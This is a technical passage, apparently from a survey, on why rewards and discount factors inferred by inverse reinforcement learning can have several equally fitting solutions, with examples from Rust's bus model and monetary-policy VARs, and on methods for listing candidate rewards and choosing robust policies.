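A record can also lack something the agent saw. Suppose a doctor responds to a patient's pallor, which nobody entered in the chart. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out that near-optimal treatment can then look suboptimal, and that standard methods may infer a misleading reward. They search for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions look optimal.

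Econometricians face the same problem with omitted variables. The treatment frequencies are still a correct reduced form for actions given the chart, but they are no longer the policy that the doctor's reward produced. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, warns that a learned reward can absorb the agent's beliefs and constraints in this way. More data of the same kind would not help. An observer who ignores the missing variable gets the usual number of solutions, but they are the wrong ones. Allowing for any possible missing variable may leave a continuum of solutions.

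### Agents who never choose second best

Rothenberg's test depends on how the distribution of behaviour responds to a small change in the parameters. Under exact maximisation, such a change usually leaves the policy the same. An agent that values the first of two actions 0.405 more than the second always takes the first, as it would if the difference were 0.3 or 0.5. The policy changes only when the difference reaches zero, where it changes discontinuously.

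This removes isolated solutions in most problems. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, and each action the agent takes is strictly better than the alternatives. Then a small enough change in the reward or the discount factor leaves every action the agent takes optimal. All nearby pairs of reward and discount factor therefore fit the policy too, unless the observer's restrictions rule them out, as a finite list of goals with a known discount factor would. An exclusion restriction does not rule them out, so ranges of discount factors fit an exact maximiser, instead of the isolated values that fit a soft-optimal agent.

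Adding private payoffs, as economists do, makes the policy vary smoothly with the reward again. The problem therefore comes from the decision rule, not from using the policy as data. The coefficients of a linear supply-and-demand model do not have this problem because they vary smoothly with the slopes of the two curves.

The rewards of an almost perfect agent are hard to estimate because it rarely makes mistakes. If two actions differ in reward by 0.405, a soft-optimal agent takes the worse one 40 per cent of the time at temperature 1, about once in 59 choices at temperature 0.1, and about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ choices at temperature 0.01. The reward difference is identified at all three temperatures if the observer knows the temperature, but at the lowest one no real record would contain the mistakes needed to estimate it.

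### An assumed decision rule

Estimating the policy requires no theory, but calculating differences in Q does, because we have to assume F. If an agent takes an action 60 per cent of the time, its advantage in Q is 0.41 under the logistic distribution, which Gumbel payoffs imply, and 0.46 under a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. At 99.9 per cent, the figures are 6.9 and 5.6.

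Many econometric reduced forms do not need this assumption. The equation BΠ = −C holds whatever the shape of the disturbances' distribution, and Σ = MMᵀ uses only variances and covariances. Discrete choice models need a stronger theory, in both economics and engineering.

Norets and Tang ask what is still identified if the economist knows only that the difference in private payoffs has mean zero, a positive density and the same distribution F in every state. With 90 mileage levels, the policy depends on F only through at most 90 quantiles and the average payoff beyond each of them. Some such F has these quantiles and averages exactly when the average payoff between any two neighbouring quantiles lies between those quantiles and similar conditions hold in the tails. For a given γ, once the scale is fixed, all the conditions are linear in the rewards, quantiles and averages, so the set of rewards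 that fit is convex if the restrictions on the reward are convex. An unknown F can then turn a single solution into a continuum, but it cannot create several isolated solutions when γ is known.

They measure the effect in simulated data from Rust's bus model, with costs that are linear in mileage and depend on two unknown parameters. When the discount factor γ is known, some parameter values that fit are five times the true ones. If costs need not be linear, some rewards that fit differ from the true ones by a factor of more than 1,000. When γ is also unknown, every value they try between 0 and 1 fits, even with linear costs, although the true value is 0.999. Requiring the quantiles of F to be within about 0.45 of the logistic ones, with more room in the tails, rules out only discount factors below 0.52.

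An unknown distribution similarly turns isolated solutions into intervals. In Abbring and Daljord's three-state example, the discount factors 0.336 and 0.948 both fit. The equation that gives them depends on the distance between the 49th and 50th percentiles of F, which is 0.040 for the logistic distribution. Suppose the observer knows this distance only to within 10 per cent, but knows the other features of F that enter the equation. Solving the equation again shows that every γ from 0.29 to 0.38 and from 0.92 to 0.97 fits. If the distance could be up to 45 per cent larger than 0.040, every γ between the two intervals would fit too.

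*Semiparametric estimation of dynamic discrete choice models*, by Buchholz, Shum and Xu, reaches a more favourable result under different assumptions. It shows that a binary choice model can be identified without specifying F if the reward is known up to a finite number of parameters, and it derives a recursive formula for the unknown quantiles. Its estimators resemble average-derivative methods, which rely on continuous variables. This probably explains much of the difference, since with 90 mileage levels the policy provides at most 90 points on F.

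Predictions can also be fairly precise even when rewards are very uncertain. Norets and Tang take γ as known and consider a change of routes that makes mileage build up more slowly. At most mileage levels, all the combinations of reward and distribution that fit the old data predict similar replacement probabilities, but the predictions vary much more from level 85 upwards.

If the observer assumes the wrong decision rule, the calculation still produces a reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that this reward remains well defined but need not be the agent's own. The observer can't detect the error from the fit of the soft-optimal rule, because any policy that gives every action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward. Under an exclusion restriction, a wrong F changes the values of the isolated discount factors and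 can change how many there are.

The harm from assuming the wrong decision rule depends on what the observer wants to know. Skalse and Abate study an observer who assumes that the policy is a softmax of the optimal Q-values. If the observer only wants to find the optimal actions, the assumption is harmless as long as the true rule gives every action a positive probability and the best actions the highest. If the observer wants to rank all policies, the only harmless error is a wrong temperature, and the same is true for an observer who assumes the soft-optimal rule. An observer who assumes exact maximisation has no guarantee if the assumed rule is wrong in any way.

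A small error in the policy can reverse the inferred ranking of actions. An agent with rewards (0.01, 0) takes the first action 50.25 per cent of the time, and one with rewards (−0.01, 0), which rank the actions in the opposite order, takes it 49.75 per cent of the time. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that for any continuous decision rule and an unrestricted reward, even the smallest error in the policy can lead to an almost opposite ranking for some rewards. Sampling error has the same effect, so this is an estimation problem, and it is worst for agents that are nearly indifferent.

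Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can produce a reward almost unrelated to the true one. This worst case requires very large shaping terms, which a known reference action rules out. In the bus example, with replacement costs fixed at 5, an error of 0.01 in γ changes the inferred maintenance costs by only 0.008 and 0.016. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the reward may avoid their negative results, but the true reward then has to satisfy the restriction.

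### A new environment

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated from past behaviour are a poor guide to the effects of new government policies, because people change their behaviour when the rules change. An agent's policy is a relationship of this kind. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) similarly argues that even a change in transition noise is likely to make a learned policy unusable.

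Lucas's argument was about ordinary reduced forms, so it supports comparing policies to them. In the supply-and-demand example, the effect of income on price would also change if buyers became more sensitive to price. The argument concerns what the rewards that fit a record predict for new environments, not how many such rewards there are.

Some forecasts are the same for every reward that fits the data. Norets and Tang prove that if the rewards change by known amounts while the transitions and discount factor stay the same, a wrong assumption about the reference action's reward does not affect the predicted behaviour. This is because the rewards that fitted before the change still differ only by potential shaping after it. In the bus example with γ = 0.9, if the price of an engine rises by 1, every reward that fits the old record predicts that the superintendent will replace 34 per cent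 of high-mileage engines, down from 50 per cent.

Solutions with different discount factors lack this protection. With γ = 0.5, replacement costs of 5 and maintenance costs of 2.40 and 4.20 fit the old record equally well, but the same price rise lowers the replacement rate to 31 per cent. Isolated solutions that arise because the discount factor is unknown can therefore predict different responses even to a simple price change.

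Two rewards that produce the same behaviour can produce different behaviour when the transitions change, even if they have the same discount factor. Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state as well. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, and we add 100 to the reward for reaching the first and subtract 100 for reaching the second. The expected reward stays the same, so behaviour does not change. If the probabilities shift to 51 and 49 per cent, the same adjustment raises the expected reward by 2, and an adjustment of 100,000 would raise it by 2,000. Because the adjustment can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny change in the transitions can make a learned reward as wrong as possible on Skalse and Abate's scale.

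Norets and Tang show that if the permitted rewards form a closed and bounded set, a small enough change in the transitions alters the predicted choice probabilities only slightly, whichever of those rewards is the true one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give one condition under which a reward learned from one expert transfers to nearby environments, and another under which a reward learned from two experts transfers to any environment. The second condition requires the two experts' environments to be sufficiently different, as measured by the angles between their sets of shaping terms. A small angle means that nearly the same changes to the reward are undetectable in both environments.

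A policy's dependence on its environment also makes it useful to observe several environments. Norets and Tang suggest comparing the retirement decisions of workers who have private pensions with those of workers who have public pensions. The two groups' incomes will develop differently, but they may value income and leisure in the same way.

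## What to do with a finite set of candidate rewards

Standard estimation software returns one reward even when several fit equally well. In Abbring and Daljord's three-state example, the discount factors 0.34 and 0.95, each paired with a different reward, imply the same policy. An engineer who fitted that model would get one of the two pairs, with no indication that the other exists.

### Several equally high peaks

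The likelihood is the probability of the observed data, viewed as a function of the unknown parameters. Maximum likelihood estimation searches for its highest point. Isolated solutions are separate peaks of equal height, and the usual search stops at whichever one it reaches. According to Bacchiocchi and Kitagawa, researchers commonly then analyse that peak as if it were the only one.

An engineer can't detect the problem from standard errors, because they measure only how sharply the likelihood falls away from the peak that the search found. Suppose a record of the three-state example contains about 6 million choices in state 2 and there is no other source of error. One engineer would report a discount factor of 0.948 with a standard error of 0.005. Another, starting the search elsewhere, would report 0.336 with a standard error of 0.009. Both estimates look precise, and more data would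 shrink both standard errors.

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters before seeing the data, and update it. If two parameters predict the same data in an environment, no amount of data from that environment can change their relative weights, so the candidates keep the odds the prior gave them. Two priors that seem neutral can give very different odds. For example, a prior could treat all discount factors γ as equally likely, or all planning horizons 1/(1 − γ) up to 100 periods. Switching from the first prior to the second multiplies the odds of γ = 0.948 against γ = 0.336 by about 160.

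As with relabelled types, a sampler may also fail to move between the peaks, so that the posterior seems to have only one. Even if the sampler finds both, reporting only the posterior mean can mislead. The average of the two pairs in the three-state example doesn't fit the observed policy. In Bacchiocchi and Kitagawa's example with two series, a shock raises the second series by 0.07 in one solution and lowers it by 0.35 in the other. The average is a fall of 0.14, which corresponds to the point (0.714, 0). The permitted solutions lie on a circle and this point is inside it, so the data rule it out.

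### Computing every solution

Bacchiocchi and Kitagawa avoid searching for peaks in the structural parameters. Their method relies on the fact that the reduced form of a vector autoregression has a likelihood with a single peak, which ordinary samplers handle well. It works as follows:

1. Draw a value of the reduced form from its posterior distribution.
2. Solve the polynomial equations for every set of structural parameters that produces this reduced form and satisfies the equality restrictions. Discard those that violate a sign restriction.
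3. Choose one of the remaining solutions at random, with weights set by the prior, or keep them all.

Repeating these steps gives a sample that moves freely between the peaks. If step 2 finds no solution, the restrictions are incompatible with that reduced form.

Step 2 is the hard one. For recursive restrictions, solving a sequence of quadratic equations is certain to find every solution. For other restrictions, Bacchiocchi and Kitagawa use a Matlab function that is documented as returning all the solutions of a polynomial system, though they note that its algorithm is not public.

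By default, they give all solutions equal weight. This is still a prior, and the data cannot support it over any other weighting. They also compute the range of probabilities that different weights could produce, for readers who don't want to choose weights. The lowest possible probability of a claim is the share of draws in which every solution satisfies it, and the highest is the share in which at least one does.

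Bacchiocchi and Kitagawa also construct confidence sets without a prior, by collecting all the solutions for every point in a confidence set for the reduced form. With enough data, the result covers all the true solutions at least as often as intended, and usually more often. It may consist of several separate intervals, and to plot them one has to match the solutions in one draw to those in the next. Bacchiocchi and Kitagawa either sort the solutions by size at each date or use one chosen response to fix the labels.

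They apply the method to the three-variable model of monetary policy described earlier, using quarterly American data from 1965 to 2006. All of their 2,000 draws of the reduced form give exactly two solutions, which disagree about what happens after an unexpected tightening of monetary policy:

| | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Rises at first, then changes little | Falls |
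| Output relative to trend | Rises at first, then falls | Rises, especially in the medium to long run |

Two widely used statistical packages, Gretl and EViews, return results consistent with the first solution. An economist who used either would conclude that tighter policy eventually reduces output, but the second solution fits the data exactly as well and implies that tighter policy raises output.

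Extra assumptions can remove one of the solutions. If the economist requires that inflation not rise in the four quarters after the tightening, the first solution disappears for most draws. The second remains, although its rise in output is hard to reconcile with the usual view of monetary policy. The economist has then chosen between the solutions by assumption, and an assumption about output could have favoured the first.

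### A version for rewards

The same method would work for an unknown discount factor. The reduced form would be the policy and the transition probabilities. For each draw, the exclusion restriction gives a polynomial in γ, and standard routines can find all its roots. Each root between 0 and 1 gives a reward through linear equations, provided the other restrictions fix the reward once γ is known. This is easier than the corresponding step for vector autoregressions, which involves many unknowns.

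The number of solutions can change from draw to draw. Suppose the observer in the three-state example records about 62,500 choices in state 2 and knows everything else exactly. The estimated probability of 0.49 then has a standard error of 0.002. If we draw this probability repeatedly from a normal distribution and solve the equation each time, about 86 per cent of the draws give two discount factors, 12 per cent give one and 2 per cent give none.

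If the solutions within each draw get equal weight, the probability that γ exceeds 0.5 is 46 per cent, excluding draws without a solution. Other weights could make it anything from 5 to 87 per cent. A longer record would widen this range. With unlimited data, it would run from 0 to 100 per cent, because every draw would have one solution on each side of 0.5.

No published method appears to combine these steps for rewards. The closest is probably Abbring and Daljord's calculation, which allows for sampling error and returns separate ranges of discount factors. One would still have to compute the reward for each discount factor and use both to make predictions. Bacchiocchi and Kitagawa say that their procedures can be used for other models in which all the structural solutions can be computed from the reduced form. They leave several such extensions to future work but do not name inverse reinforcement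 learning among them.

### Observing the demonstrator elsewhere

Once the observer has a complete list of candidate rewards, the most direct response is to look for a situation in which they would lead to different behaviour. More demonstrations of the original kind won't help. According to *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025), researchers have proposed using demonstrations in other environments, demonstrations by other experts, and direct human feedback, but this extra information is not always available.

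A finite list makes the extra observations easier to plan, because the observer can compute each candidate's policy in every environment that is practical to arrange and choose the environment where the policies differ most. In the three-state example, even millions of choices in the original environment could not show which of the two candidates is right. If both actions led to the same future, however, the agent would choose action 1 in states 1 and 2 about 52 per cent of the time under one candidate and 57 per cent under the other. By a standard calculation, about 1,100 choices in those states would then be enough to tell which is right, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way.

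With two candidate rewards, the observer needs only one reliable difference in behaviour to tell them apart. This is easier than the problem in the theorems about several known environments, where the observer has to rule out every direction in a continuum of rewards. The test assumes that the demonstrator has the same reward and discount factor in the new environment. If the new environment also changes what people want, the test may reject both candidates or, worse, favour the wrong one.

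Human feedback can sometimes replace a new environment. Suppose the observer can offer the demonstrator something of known value, and asks whether they would prefer one unit now or two units two periods later. With a discount factor of 0.336, the later offer is worth 0.23 units today, so the demonstrator should take the first. With 0.948, it is worth 1.80, so they should wait. Asking what the demonstrator likes could also distinguish a maximiser of r from a minimiser of −r, which the observer cannot do from behaviour alone. The observer then has to trust that people answer truthfully and know their own preferences.

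### Choosing a policy for every candidate

If no further evidence is available, one can look for a policy that is acceptable whichever candidate is true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing methods instead take an arbitrary reward from those that fit and optimise it as if it were the true one, without estimating how much harm this could do.

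Lazzati and Metelli describe a task by the available choices and by the loss L(r, x) from making choice x when the true reward is r. In planning, x is a policy, and the loss is the amount by which its total reward falls short of the best possible total under r. They recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss,

minₓ maxᵣ L(r, x),

where r runs over all the candidates. They call the resulting loss the uninformativeness of the evidence for the task. If it is too large, no choice is safe in the worst case, and one has to collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

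The bus example shows what the rule does. Take the two sparsest rewards compared earlier. Reward A is 0.59 for maintenance and −1.61 for replacement at low mileage, and reward B is 9.44 for maintenance at low mileage and −14.48 for replacement at high mileage, with zeros elsewhere. An engineer has to choose a policy for the harder route, where maintenance always leads to high mileage. The bus starts with a worn engine, and γ is 0.9. The losses in total discounted reward are:

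| Policy | Loss under A | Loss under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace every worn engine | 0 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| Never replace | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Choose between these by lottery, with an 8 per cent chance of the first | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

An engineer who happened to recover reward A and optimised it would risk a loss of 31.5. Never replacing the engine limits the loss to 2.8, and the lottery lowers it slightly further.

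With a finite list, linear programming can find the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, using one constraint on the loss for each candidate. A continuum involves infinitely many constraints, and Lazzati and Metelli note that whether the problem is tractable depends on the task and the type of evidence. Their algorithm covers one class of tasks, estimating how strongly an agent prefers one policy to another. The worst-case loss over a continuum can also be unbounded, because if the transitions change and rewards are unbounded, large shaping terms can make almost any policy arbitrarily bad under some reward that fits the evidence. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by assuming rewards lie between 0 and 1.

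When planning with a known discount factor, the robust choice of policy is the same whether the candidates are only two rewards, A and B, or also include every reward on the segment between them. This is because a policy's loss is a convex function of the reward, so its largest value on that segment occurs at A or B.

This argument fails when the candidates have different discount factors, because their totals are then on different scales. A reward of 1 in every period adds up to about 19 at γ = 0.948 but only 1.5 at γ = 0.336. The worst-case rule would mostly limit losses under the candidate with the higher discount factor, unless the engineer first rescaled the losses, for instance by dividing each by the gap between the best and worst policies.

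If the task is to output a reward, the robust answer is the one that minimises the largest possible error, and it may not fit the evidence. Lazzati and Metelli call this counterintuitive, since the field has concentrated on finding rewards that do fit. For example, when the loss is the ordinary distance between rewards, the robust answer to two candidates is their midpoint, which describes the demonstrator poorly.

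A more serious objection is that the rule does not depend on how plausible the candidates are. Suppose an agent's reward is (0.405, 0) if it is maximising and (−0.405, 0) if it is minimising. The robust policy chooses each action half the time, which limits the loss per choice to 0.20 in both cases. Few people would want an assistant to hedge against the possibility that its user is minimising their own reward. Lazzati and Metelli adopt the worst-case rule because they assume no probability distribution over the candidates. An observer who assigns probabilities can minimise the expected loss instead, but those probabilities come from the prior, not the demonstrations.

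### Questions with one answer

Some questions have the same answer under every candidate reward. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) calls a counterfactual identified if all the rewards that fit the data predict the same behaviour in it. The paper gives a test for this when the discount factor is known and the reward is otherwise unrestricted.

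The test starts from the fact that the rewards of a reference action determine all the others. If r₀ lists the reference action's rewards in every state, the rewards of action a are

rₐ = Aₐr₀ + bₐ, with Aₐ = (I − γPₐ)(I − γP₀)⁻¹,

where Pₐ and P₀ are the transition matrices and bₐ depends on the observed policy. The ambiguity lies entirely in r₀. A counterfactual is therefore identified if varying r₀ leaves the predicted policy unchanged. Suppose the change multiplies the rewards of each action a by a matrix Hₐ, possibly adds known amounts, and replaces Aₐ by Ãₐ because the transitions are new. The prediction is then identified exactly when

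HₐAₐ = ÃₐH₀

for every action a. The condition involves only the discount factor, the transitions and the proposed change, so one can check it without estimating any reward.

Adding known amounts to the rewards always passes the test, as earlier work showed. Removing an action also passes if everything else stays the same. In the bus example with γ = 0.9, if the company forbids replacing low-mileage engines, every reward that fits the old record implies that the superintendent will replace 48 per cent of worn engines instead of 50 per cent.

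Changing the transitions usually fails the test, and so does changing rewards by a percentage. If the cost of replacing an engine rises by 0.5, all the rewards that fit predict a replacement rate of 42 per cent at high mileage. If it rises by 10 per cent, the prediction depends on the original cost. It is 42 per cent if the cost was 5 in both states, but 49 per cent under the log-policy reward. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that Rust's calculation of the demand for new engines has this problem if one reads it as a proportional change in replacement costs.

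Their study of American farmland shows that the difference matters in practice. An earlier model of whether owners plant crops had set some of the costs of switching between uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated these costs from land prices and rejected the assumption that they were zero. Both versions of the model still predict the same long-run response of land use to crop returns, which passes the test. But they predict opposite responses to an increase in the cost of replanting crops, which is similar to a tax on fertiliser.

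Correct assumptions about the form of the reward can identify more predictions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that identifying predicted behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for identifying predicted welfare.

van der Laan and colleagues prove a related result about comparisons between policies. Potential shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount from a given starting point, so the difference in value between two policies is the same for every reward that fits. One can therefore calculate it with the log-policy reward, without finding the true one. They apply this to an agent who has to reoptimise after losing some of its options, and they construct confidence intervals for how much its value changes. Their result holds only for the agent's own discount factor and transition probabilities.

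Both sets of results take the discount factor as known, so they apply within each candidate pair but do not guarantee agreement between pairs. With a finite list, we can instead calculate the answer under each candidate and compare. Suppose the bus record had left only the discount factors 0.5 and 0.9. Starting with a worn engine, maintaining it forever is better than installing a new one every month under both, but the advantage is 1.6 with a discount factor of 0.5 and 14.5 with 0.9.

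A continuum of candidate rewards usually gives an interval of possible values for a single predicted number, but two isolated candidates give at most two values. If those values are 52 and 57 per cent, reporting "between 52 and 57 per cent" would wrongly suggest that 54 per cent is possible.

In Bacchiocchi and Kitagawa's second application, which uses changes in volatility, the two shocks that might represent monetary policy both reduce industrial production and raise unemployment. So an economist who only wants to know whether tighter policy causes a short-run downturn does not have to choose between them, though the confidence intervals around this answer are wide.

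### Training AI systems on inferred rewards

Engineers often infer a reward to train a system that will act in situations the demonstrations do not cover. Rawat and Rust cite Google Maps, where researchers estimated a route preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes. They believe this is the largest published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning. At that scale nobody can compute every solution, and the optimiser's starting point may determine which of several equivalent rewards the system receives.

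If the optimiser chooses the wrong candidate, the fit to the demonstrations will not show it, because the right candidate would fit equally well. Testing on held-out demonstrations or collecting more of them does not help if they come from the same environment, since equivalent rewards also give those demonstrations the same probability.

The error would appear when the system faces new options or new consequences, or pursues the reward more effectively than the demonstrator did. Engineers can check for the error before deployment by training several times from different starting points and comparing which actions are best under each learned reward in new environments. If the actions differ, the demonstrations did not determine the reward. Agreement is weaker evidence that they did, because every run might have reached the same peak.
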